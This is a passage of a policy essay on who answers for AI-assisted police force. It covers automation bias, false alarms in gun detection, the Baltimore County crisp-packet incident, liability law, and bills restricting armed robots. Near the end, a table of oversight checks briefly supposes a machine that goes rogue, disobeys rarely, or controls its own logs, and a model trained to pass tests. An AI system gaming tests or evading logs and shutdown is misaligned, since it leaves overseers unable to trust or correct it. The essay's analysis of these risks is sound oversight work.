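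Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Someone who is right 72% of the time and assumes the robot is equally good has no reason to prefer their own answer when the two conflict. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was any good, and nobody told them how they were doing. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent followed it more often, while those who felt surer of their first answer were more likely to keep it. The task was deliberately hard and didn't imitate real drone work, so the percentages don't carry over to a police control room. But an officer there might also have only a glimpse of an unclear scene and no way of knowing how often the machine is right.

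Other evidence suggests that people are more sceptical. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following the robot blindly, although people don't always notice what has influenced them. Both findings could be right if people distrust a machine's moral advice but trust it to identify objects. A patrol machine that sends an officer a picture labelled "handgun" seems to report a fact, and the officer may draw a moral conclusion from it without feeling that she took moral advice.

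People have long trusted technical evidence. Adensamer and Klausner cite research in which DNA evidence made a conviction significantly more likely in otherwise weak cases. They also argue that people see algorithms as more neutral than humans, which lets their users avoid justifying their own actions.

### A thousand false alarms for ten guns

Because guns are rare, the officer who approves shots would also spend most of her time reviewing false alarms. Suppose a city's cameras capture a million views of people, ten of which show a real gun, and the software catches 99% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate.

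If a careful reviewer checks these alerts, confirming nine in ten of the real guns and rejecting 95% of the false alarms, the police receive about nine true alerts and 50 false ones. The reviewer spares 950 people an encounter with armed officers, but about five in six of the people the police do confront have no gun.

A reviewer may not stay that careful. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. An officer who has correctly cancelled 99 alerts in a row may cancel the hundredth too, even if it shows a real gun. Over-trust and boredom lead to opposite mistakes, so a department can't fix both by telling her to be more sceptical.

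### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025 police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew guns on four teenagers because software had mistaken a packet of crisps for a firearm. This happened after a human check had worked. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that Omnilert software analyses pictures from more than 7,000 school cameras. When it detects something like a gun, trained safety staff are meant to either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Myriam Rogers, the schools superintendent, summed up the safeguard as "humans have to verify".

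That evening Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The times below come from the school system, except the 7.21 dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* takes from the students' later legal complaint.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sent an alert |
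| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police liaison officer reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station |
| 7.21 pm | The police sent officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrived |

At least six police cars came. According to the complaint, officers ordered the four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer told them as he left, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

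The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that Omnilert's own monitoring staff checked the image first and verified it because it "closely resembled a gun being held". A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, and said the object still looked like a gun to most people. Police had shown Allen the picture, which he said looked like a bag of chips. The school system's reviewers thought so too and cancelled the alert within two minutes.

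Officers came anyway because the alert had reached people who had no part in checking it. Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people received it, five in the school system and ten in the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture of Allen's hand. Investigators thought this could make someone overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed that message only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

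In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, however, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the cancellation. If she saw the cancellation and ignored it, more of the fault is hers, but if she never saw it, much of the fault lies with the design of the alerts and the training. The inspector general couldn't confirm who had attended that training because nobody produced attendance records. The official timeline contradicts CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which places the cancellation after the search and so makes the reviewers look much slower.

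The warning also became more definite as people passed it on. The software had flagged an object for someone to check. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, summarising a report by Ars Technica, says the principal's message mentioned that the object might not be a weapon. But the officers who drove to the school were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". According to the lawsuit, they had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Engel also asks why none of the ten police employees who had received the alert told the officers about the packet.

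The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, reasoning that it analyzes objects and movement, not race. As reported, that reasoning is too weak. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about dark hands in poor light, and only a comparison of false alarm rates would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the four students, who are all Black, had been white. A finding about the software doesn't answer that question.

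The county's own records showed the base rate problem. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's version of this figure, that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The two figures differ slightly in meaning, because an alert about a police officer's holstered gun would be correct but require no response. Engel puts the number of false alarms at 12 a day. Spread over 7,000 cameras, that is one per camera about every 19 months, so software that is right almost all the time can still send staff a false alarm every two hours.

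Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Its system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, so it has reason to worry about misses. Accepting many false alarms is defensible if somebody reliably filters them out. After the lawsuit, the company said "a canceled alert must stay canceled". But the inspector general found that the schools lose control over alerts once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

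Omnilert and the superintendent said the system had worked as designed. The police said their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. Each may be right about their own part, which makes it hard to say who should answer for the incident as a whole.

### What makes approval more than a formality

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to the results of a partly automated system. Imagine an observer trying to predict whether a weapon will fire. The measure compares the observer's uncertainty before and after learning what the machine saw and recommended:

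human share = uncertainty left after learning the machine's part ÷ total uncertainty

If the officer approves every recommendation, no uncertainty is left and her share is zero. If the machine recommends firing in half of all encounters and waiting in the other half, and she overrules it one time in 20, the total entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory) is 1 bit. About 0.29 bits are left once the recommendation is known, so her share is 29%. The share measures her influence, not how good her judgement is, so an officer who overruled the machine whenever a 20-sided die landed on 1 would also score 29%.

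Douer and Meyer find that the human share of responsibility is often low even when people perform major parts of the task. They conclude that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" are misleading, because a person may be required to control the machine without being able to. To control it, an officer needs time, information that the machine hasn't filtered, and the authority to refuse.

The reviewers in Baltimore County had about two minutes, but an officer watching the man with the phone might have only two seconds. A rule could keep the gun locked if the officer runs out of time to decide. That would sometimes let an armed attacker act first, but if nobody else is in danger, the attacker could damage only the machine.

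Independent information might be a full video with sound, a second camera or a colleague at the scene. Omnilert's staff reviewed an image that the software had already misclassified, and made the same mistake. The school system's reviewers also received a short video, which may be why they did better. A department could require an officer to say what she sees before the software shows her its label. That wouldn't be enough on its own, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants also answered first and still switched more often than not when the machine's answer differed from theirs.

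Authority means that a refusal binds everybody. The school system's reviewers had the power to cancel alerts, but one message to the school's police officer bypassed it. The officer reviewing an alert also has to be able to reject it without ruining her career. If she rejects it and the gun is real, people may die and everyone will know she had a warning. If she approves it and the man was holding a phone, she can point out that the software was 90% confident, the figure the complaint gives for the Kenwood alert. A department could test how its staff respond to this pressure by mixing known false alerts into their work, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

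### The officer who approved

If the officer approves the shot and the man dies holding his phone, his family's main route to a federal court is section 1983, a law from 1871 that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The family would have to show that the force was unreasonable. Courts judge this by what the officer knew at the time, and she knew that the software had classified the object in his hand as a handgun. Her mistake might therefore count as reasonable, even if the software was wrong far more often than she realised.

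An officer who approved a shot recommended by AI could claim qualified immunity even if the force was unreasonable. This protects officials from paying damages unless the law already made clear that their conduct was unlawful, which usually requires an earlier decision on similar facts. No court seems to have ruled on such a case, so the first families to sue would be at a disadvantage. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the Supreme Court said that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful even in novel circumstances, which would help families in an outrageous case. But since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), courts may grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was lawful, so the first lawsuit could leave no precedent for later families to use.

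The criminal review of the Dallas bombing ended in January 2018, when the grand jury declined to bring charges. A grand jury decides in secret whether there is enough evidence to prosecute and doesn't publish its reasons, so the decision gave police chiefs no guidance on when a robot may carry a bomb.

If no officer decided to fire, the victim's family faces a different difficulty. They can't sue the machine under section 1983 because it isn't a "person", and the constitutional limits on police force cover only stops that police make by means they intentionally apply. A city could argue that a machine that fired because of a fault was an accident. In response, the family could cite *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), in which police had placed a lorry across a dark road and a fleeing driver died when he hit it. Nobody decided at that moment to kill him, but the Supreme Court held that the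 police had seized him, because they had set up the roadblock to stop him and it did. The family could argue that an armed patrol machine is also a means that police set up to stop people, even if no officer decides when it fires.

Criminal charges against the officer would be harder still. Prosecutors would generally have to prove a guilty state of mind, and an officer who honestly believed the label may not have had one. Yet the person nearest to the machine can be the easiest to prosecute. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators concluded that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Douer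 and Meyer call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

A supplier may shift responsibility for an AI's mistakes to police officers before any happen. Axon, the maker of the Taser, already sells Policy Chat, an assistant that searches a department's rules and answers officers' questions about them. The ACLU points out that Axon promises instant answers and a "confident decision", but warns officers to "always verify with the official policy source". If the assistant gets a rule wrong and an officer acts on it, the warning leaves her responsible for not having checked, which the ACLU calls a trap.

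The warning is sensible for someone at a desk who can check the manual, but much less useful on the street, where an officer with time to read the manual doesn't need the assistant. A former police commander also told the ACLU that officers might neglect their training because they expect to ask the AI. The ACLU considers Policy Chat less worrying than software that writes police reports, and its published examples involve matters such as domestic violence calls and off-duty work. The same arrangement would be far more serious if the question were whether to fire.

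People in the UK survey feared that police would blame the AI, but Axon's disclaimer shifts blame from the AI's supplier to the officer. Both can happen after the same death. The department could discipline the officer for trusting the software, while her lawyer argues in court that trusting it was reasonable. The victim's family might then see her punished but receive no compensation from her.

### The city

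The city has more money than the officer, but suing it is hard for a different reason. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed people to sue cities under section 1983 only if the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, so employing the person who did it isn't enough. Cities don't have qualified immunity, though, so the lack of an earlier case wouldn't protect them.

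A machine could make it easier to prove that the city had a policy. When an officer shoots a man for ignoring an order, the city can say that she broke its rules. But if a police chief approved a setting that makes every patrol machine fire a Taser after two ignored orders, the setting looks very much like a policy. If a machine faithfully copies bad human answers, the city's responsibility might therefore be easier to trace than it is when one officer acts on prejudice.

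A plain error would be harder for the family to sue over. If the city's policy was to shoot only at people with guns and the software mistook a man's phone for a gun, the family would probably have to prove that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious danger. A record of thousands of false alarms would help them show that officials knew of the danger. The city would answer that it hired reviewers because of those false alarms. If the court decided that nobody had violated the man's rights, the claim against the city would normally fail too.

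Adensamer and Klausner want the debate to focus more on the responsibility of organisations and on the rights of employees who have to work with automated systems. In US police cases, organisations already bear most of the financial responsibility. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied civil rights payments by 81 police agencies and found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments had paid 99.98% of the money. Making the city directly liable would change little about who pays, but it would matter to families who now get nothing because the individual officer has immunity.

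### The manufacturer and the people behind the answers

Product liability lets injured people sue a manufacturer, in some versions without proving that it was careless. The family could argue that the machine's design was defective or that the manufacturer hadn't warned the police about its limits. For a design claim, many states require proof that a safer design was practical. The manufacturer could reply that a design with fewer false alarms would have missed more guns. The family might do better by pointing to a cheap safeguard, such as a lock that opens only after an officer has watched the video.

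There is some precedent for blaming the maker of a police weapon. In 2008 a federal jury in California considered the death of Robert Heston, whom police had shocked repeatedly with Tasers. The jury cleared the officers but found the manufacturer partly responsible because the company hadn't warned them about the danger of prolonged shocks. Courts have been less certain whether software alone is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead, but only as far as it concerned the app's design.

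A manufacturer's best defence may be the human approval rule. Omnilert stresses that the school system's staff made the decision and that its own involvement ended when they closed the alert. A court might accept that a principal who acts on a cancelled alert breaks the causal link between the software and the harm. It might also find that a company which sends alerts to 15 people should have expected someone to miss a cancellation eventually, and planned for it. The court could also consider advertising. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that its system distinguishes guns from objects such as phones and hand tools.

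The Kenwood case may let courts answer some of these questions. On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the director of school safety and police officers. The director is one of the three people who cancelled the alert. The students' claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence, and Engel also mentions product liability. They want damages and an order that stops the schools using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Omnilert has apologised to the students and says it will respond in court.

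Omnilert's software only looks for guns, so this lawsuit won't decide who is responsible for a machine that learned from people's answers when to use force. The people who gave those answers are poor candidates for blame. Each judged a few stories, probably without knowing what the model would control. Although several thousand of them caused the result together, removing any one would not have changed it.

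The people who chose the questions and the raters had far more influence. If the manufacturer asked only what an *officer* should do, left out people the police often stop, or recorded a 60–40 split simply as "acceptable", the family could argue that it had designed the machine carelessly. To prove this, they would need each rater's original answers, which the manufacturer might refuse to hand over, calling them trade secrets. If the city chose the raters itself, perhaps from among its own officers, the family would have a stronger case against it, because the city would struggle to deny that the raters' answers were its policy.

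### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think the problem isn't limited to gaps in US law. The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen.

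Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed for a wrongful killing. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander didn't choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to hold him responsible for its choice. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow believed that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

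A common reply is to blame an earlier decision. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry on autonomous weapons, argues that present-day weapons are still tools, and that the person who decides to switch one on may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon. The entry concedes that this reply is weakest when a machine does something unpredictable, because blaming the person who switched it on may then seem unfair.

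But although a police chief can't know which man the patrol machine will shoot by mistake, she can know roughly how often it will make mistakes. If tests show that it mistakes a harmless person for a threat once in 10,000 encounters, and the city expects a million encounters a year, she can know that this will happen about 100 times a year. Matthias's argument is a reason not to blame her for failing to foresee a particular death, but it doesn't excuse her choice to accept that number by deploying the machine.

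In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges and other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable rate of failure. Regulators answer for the rate they set, manufacturers for meeting it, and users for using the product properly. If all of them have done their jobs, a death may be nobody's fault. This is easier to accept for a bridge, since everyone who crosses it shares the risk and the benefit. A police machine's mistakes may fall mainly on people in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, who may have had little say in setting the tolerable rate.

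Under strict liability, a family could get compensation for a wrongful killing without proving that anyone was at fault. US law already applies this rule to some dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. A legislature could make the city pay for every wrongful shooting by its machines and let it recover the money from the manufacturer if the product was defective. Families would get compensation quickly, and an insurer would have a reason to ask for the machine's false alarm rate before it went on patrol.

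People want more than compensation after a killing. A city could treat the payments as a running cost, and the dead man's neighbours would help pay them through their taxes. The philosopher John Danaher calls the remaining problem a "retribution gap", because people want to punish someone who deserves it and may find nobody who does. One remedy is to name a senior official in advance who must certify the tests and can refuse to deploy the machine. An official who signed without reading the results would deserve punishment for signing.

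### A traffic light in Germany

German law shows that a state can take responsibility for its machines without finding a careless official, although its general rule still requires someone to have been at fault. Under that rule, a person harmed by a police officer's breach of duty normally sues the state rather than the officer. The state can recover the money from the officer only if she acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A claim under this rule could fail if everyone had reasonably trusted the software.

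North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, goes further. Its authorities, including the police, must compensate people for damage caused by unlawful measures even if no official was at fault. In December 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to traffic lights that malfunctioned and showed green to two conflicting streams of traffic. The court treated the false green light as an unlawful measure by the authority, so the driver didn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A lawyer for the family of the man with the phone could make the same argument about a machine that wrongly identified a gun.

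Suing the manufacturer may also become easier in Germany than in the United States. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. If a model was trained on thousands of people's answers, a victim's family could therefore be spared from having to identify whose answers led it to shoot.

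## Which laws and independent checks would limit such machines?

No law in force seems to deal specifically with a police machine that learned when to use force from human answers. The closest rules cover military-style equipment, armed drones, software that assesses people, and weapons of war. Bans on arming robots would prevent the deaths people fear most, but most of those bans are still bills. They also don't apply to software that sends armed officers to the wrong person. Independent checks, such as outside testing and investigation, would therefore be useful whether or not a city arms its machines.

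### Permission in California

AB 481, the California law behind San Francisco's vote on lethal robots, dates from 2021 and is still in force. It covers drones, ground robots, armoured vehicles, explosive breaching tools and tear gas. Before a local police department buys or uses this equipment, the elected body that oversees the department must approve a written policy in public. It may do so only if the policy protects people's rights and no reasonable alternative to the equipment would keep officers and civilians as safe. The department must then report each year on how it used the equipment and on any complaints, and the elected body decides whether to renew its approval.

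California's AB 481 doesn't prohibit any weapon. A council could approve a patrol machine with a gun, as San Francisco's supervisors briefly approved robots with bombs. The law doesn't bind federal agents. A department probably wouldn't need approval for software that ranks emergency calls, because the law applies to listed equipment.

AB 481 sets no fines, so if the police ignore it, the elected body has to act or a resident has to go to court. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, write that the city's police have expanded their drone use faster than their written policy, and that this use has evaded local and state oversight. Control of the budget may not help a council much when police receive private donations. The Chinese-language World Journal's *警用無人機遍布加州天空 隱私危機掀民怨* reports that a cryptocurrency billionaire gave San Francisco's police $9.4 million in 2025 for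 drones and surveillance.

### Laws on armed drones

Since 2018, US federal law has barred anyone from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it, with fines of up to $25,000. A "dangerous weapon" is one that can readily cause death or serious injury, so a drone with pepper spray might be legal. Guariglia wrote in November 2026 that Americans are realising they have no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots, which is too sweeping for drones.

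Oregon, Nevada, Wisconsin, Virginia, North Carolina, Vermont and Maine had banned armed police drones by 2017, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. Florida followed later that year. Penalties and exemptions vary. In Wisconsin, for example, flying an armed drone is a felony, but the law exempts the armed forces and the National Guard.

North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015. The original bill would have banned all weapons, but a police association lobbied against it and legislators narrowed the ban. State law therefore leaves police free to put a Taser or pepper spray on a drone.

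A bill in Congress, Senator Jim Justice's De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026, would set up a national trial within the FAA of police drones with "non-lethal" devices, according to his office. The drones would be used in emergencies such as shootings and hostage-taking. Justice argues that they would protect officers without deadly force. The trial could produce useful evidence if it also counted the bystanders that drones injured and the times police used one when they could have waited.

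None of these drone laws would have applied in Dallas, where the robot travelled on the ground.

### Bills on armed robots

Several bills to restrict weaponized robots would exempt the police. New York State's proposal would stop civilians from arming robots but exempt police and the military. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts this with a Montana proposal that would also restrict local police.

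California's legislature tried to ban armed robots for police too. AB 2681 would have made it an infraction, a minor offence, to make, sell or operate one. POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) notes that the bill deliberately had no exception for law enforcement. Both chambers passed it unanimously, according to the legal news site Mondaq, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it would block potentially beneficial police uses and stop agencies from using robotic force in certain circumstances.

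The New York City Police Department (NYPD) already forbids its officers to arm robots, but it could change that policy by itself. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* describes a 2026 bill by Jennifer Gutierrez that would make the ban permanent. The bill would forbid the NYPD to use or threaten to use an armed robot, or to use any robot in a way likely to injure someone. It does not cover drones. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) praised an earlier bill with similar wording. The council doesn't appear to have passed either one. In Atlanta, council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act because she was worried about AI in policing and the military. City leaders were still debating it in October 2026, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate*.

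Massachusetts came closest to a broad state law. Its bill H.5444 would ban making, selling or using armed robots, and would also ban using any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone. Offenders would face criminal penalties, and people they harmed could sue. Mondaq lists exemptions for federal defence work, the state's National Guard and defence contractors. The state attorney general could also issue waivers for research and teaching.

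The police have their own exceptions, including bomb disposal and emergencies with an imminent threat. If the emergency exception covers armed robots, police in Massachusetts could still do what police did in Dallas. They would need a warrant wherever the constitution requires one, and would have to report periodically on how they use robots. The ACLU of Massachusetts said an earlier version of the bill would require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency, and would let the public request records of how police used the robot.

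Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reports that legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The House passed the latest one by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026, and it was before a Senate committee in June. The formal session ended on 31 July, and there seems to be no public report that the Senate had passed the bill by then. Informal sessions continue, but one member's objection can usually stop a bill in them. Governing reports that the previous version failed, although Boston Dynamics and the ACLU both supported it.

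In June 2026 EFF said such rules should cover both drones and robots, rule out less-lethal as well as deadly force, and stop cities from buying armed machines. New York City's bill omits drones, North Dakota's law allows less-lethal weapons, and San Francisco's rule bans only deadly force, so all three fall short of this standard.

Stanley (2022), in *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, sets out the ACLU's version, which is stricter about contact. Under it, robots shouldn't even push or nudge people, and they should enter private property only where an officer legally could. Police should need an elected body's approval to use them, and the public should know about them. Stanley would let that body approve a fixed list of uses, and police could later ask for more. This would reverse the usual order, in which police find a new use for a machine and the public hears about it later.

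### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers software that American equipment laws miss. It bans a few uses, including predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of that person. It classes others as "high-risk", which means they are legal but subject to extra duties. The high-risk list includes software that police use to assess whether someone may offend, judge how reliable evidence is, or profile people during an investigation. It also covers software that ranks emergency calls, like the models that changed their rankings when a caller mentioned a suspect's race or religion.

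The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include machines that use force. A patrol machine would probably count as high-risk only if it did one of the listed jobs, such as recognising faces at a distance. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but that exemption doesn't cover ordinary policing.

Makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also help those people avoid relying on it too much. The police department must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These rules are sensible, but people in the drone experiment usually deferred to the robot despite a warning, so a department should have to measure how often its staff correctly overrule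 the machine.

The act also requires makers to keep logs and examine their training data for bias, which could expose a model that learned from prejudiced human answers. National regulators enforce the rules. But the makers of most high-risk police systems assess their own compliance before sale, and the public can't see the part of the EU's register that lists police systems.

The outright bans already apply, but the duties for high-risk systems don't yet. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect that July and moved the date for systems on this list to 2 December 2027.

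### Why rules for war may not reach the police

The November 2026 talks in Geneva were about weapons of war. Before they began, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin that year. On 21 November, countries at the talks agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* adds that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding. The talks require consensus, so any country can block a deal. Activists accused Russia and the United States of weakening this one.

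Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover police. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. Other treaties allow police to use weapons that soldiers can't. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for law enforcement.

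The law of war would also be too permissive for a police machine. A soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, so an autonomous weapon could comply with that law and still kill people whom police would have no right to shoot.

Heyns first raised autonomous weapons at the UN as a human rights problem, and human rights law covers police as well as soldiers. Writing for Carnegie Council, the UN's former disarmament chief Angela Kane recalls pressing countries to move the debate from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where she felt it clearly belonged. The move brought in the officials who negotiate weapons treaties but made policing a side issue. In *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015), Amnesty International asked the Geneva talks for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly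 because it expected them to spread to the police.

### What company promises are worth

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and China's Unitree, publicly pledged not to support the arming of their products. They also asked the rest of the industry to join them (Wessling, 2022, *San Francisco will allow police to use robots with deadly force*).

Stanley reports that Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does. A police department that depends on the company for software and repairs therefore has a reason to comply.

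But the pledge binds only the six companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, which also makes robot dogs, didn't sign, and had already built one that carries a rifle and marketed it to the military. The maker of the Dallas robot didn't sign either. A company can also change its mind, as Skydio's chief executive did about military drones. A city could make a promise more durable by writing it into the purchase contract, with a refund and the loss of technical support if either side breaks it.

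Some companies also want a law. Mondaq reports that Boston Dynamics and two robotics organisations testified in favour of the Massachusetts proposal in July 2025. Boston Dynamics may have been acting out of self-interest, since armed robots frighten customers and a law would bind its competitors. Its testimony still counts in the bill's favour, because the company was asking for limits on its own sales.

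### The police case against a total ban

Supporters of San Francisco's policy told the city's supervisors that robots could keep officers out of deadly situations. Some added that robots might reduce killings, since officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives. Mayor London Breed's office said police had to be able to use technology if it could end an attack on innocent people. *Policing Police Robots* predicts another argument, that police must be ready for criminals or terrorists who print swarms of small armed drones. A total ban would also have to cover machines that few people fear. The ACLU's rule against pushing would probably stop a robot from blocking a school gunman.

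Stanley replies that such emergencies are a tiny share of the situations in which police use force, and that much of that force is unjustified. He notes that more than 98% of US police shootings since 2013 had led to no criminal charges against the officer. He thinks officers will inevitably overuse a weapon they can use from a distance at no risk to themselves. A weak signal could also make it hit the wrong person, and a hacker could take it over.

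There is little evidence on which side is right about armed robots. World Journal cites a February 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that unarmed drones shortened response times but found no evidence that they reduced police shootings or the use of force. Police shootings are rare enough that a real reduction could be hard to detect, and the drone in Redmond may well have prevented one. But departments that want to arm drones can't yet cite a proven reduction from unarmed ones.

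The emergency argument supports at most a limited right to arm machines. It doesn't justify letting software choose whom to shoot, because an officer can control the robot during a siege. A legislature could ban autonomous force without taking away anything police are known to use now, and debate separately whether to allow remote-controlled force as a last resort. The Policing Project argues that supporters of armed robots also have a reason to want clear rules, because one badly regulated use that hurts someone could turn the public against rescue robots as well.

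### Checks short of a ban

Six checks would be useful for police AI that a legislature allows, including unarmed systems. Each works better against some failures than others.

| Check | Error | Faithful copying | Going rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing training data and rater instructions | Limited help | Strong | Limited help |
| Testing before use | Strong for common errors | Only if testers look for bias | May miss rare disobedience |
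| Tamper-proof logs | Help find the cause | Show patterns over many cases | Strong, if the machine can't control them |
| Tested shutdown | Only if someone notices in time | Weak | Strong |
| Independent investigation | Strong after the event | Strong if it compares similar cases | Strong after the event |
| Civilian board that can withdraw a system | Prevents repeats | Strong | Prevents repeats |

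Publishing the training data would let outsiders see whether the raters judged what an officer should do or what a machine should do, and how much they disagreed. The data would need to include each rater's answers, with names removed, not just the majority label.

Outsiders would also need many answers to detect bias. Suppose raters read two versions of a story that differ only in the man's race, and 30% approve of a shock in one version and 36% in the other. With 1,000 answers to each version, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With 50 answers to each, it would do so more than half the time. If manufacturers object that publishing the data would reveal trade secrets, a city could let independent researchers study the full data under a confidentiality agreement and publish the instructions and their findings.

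*Testing before use* works best when someone other than the manufacturer chooses the cases and keeps them secret, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass. Testers would need about 30,000 staged encounters without a wrongful shot to be 95% confident that a machine wrongly fires in fewer than one in 10,000. At 100 encounters a day, that would take 300 days, and a software update could outdate the results. Simulations are faster but leave out some of the confusion of a real street. A city could start with the machine unarmed and record what it would have done, which tests its judgement on real people without putting them at risk from its weapon.

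Testers also need money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes draft rules for the US military that would require realistic testing of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee those tests.

*Tamper-proof logs* can store in each record a short code, called a hash, calculated from the record before it. If anyone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the stored one. The machine can send the latest hash to an outside body every few seconds, so that nobody can later rewrite the whole chain unnoticed. But a matching hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since the machine made it. If the machine wrote "armed man, refusing commands" about the man with the phone, the log would preserve the mistake. Investigators need the original video and sound,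 the software's label and confidence, and a record of what the supervising officer saw and did.

The draft military rules would also require records of how a system selected its targets, and central reporting of failures and near misses. The rules wouldn't apply to police, but a police version could require a record of every time an officer refused to take a shot the machine recommended. Those records could reveal a dangerous model before it killed anyone.

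Someone must check the logs, and police would find it harder to skip an audit run by an outsider. Virginia requires police to audit their licence plate readers every 30 days, but in a state survey, 17 of the 191 agencies that use them said they didn't. Potomac Local's *Virginia lawmakers push statewide ban on license plate readers* (2026) adds that nine had shared data with federal or out-of-state agencies without a court order. These figures are self-reported, so the true numbers may be higher.

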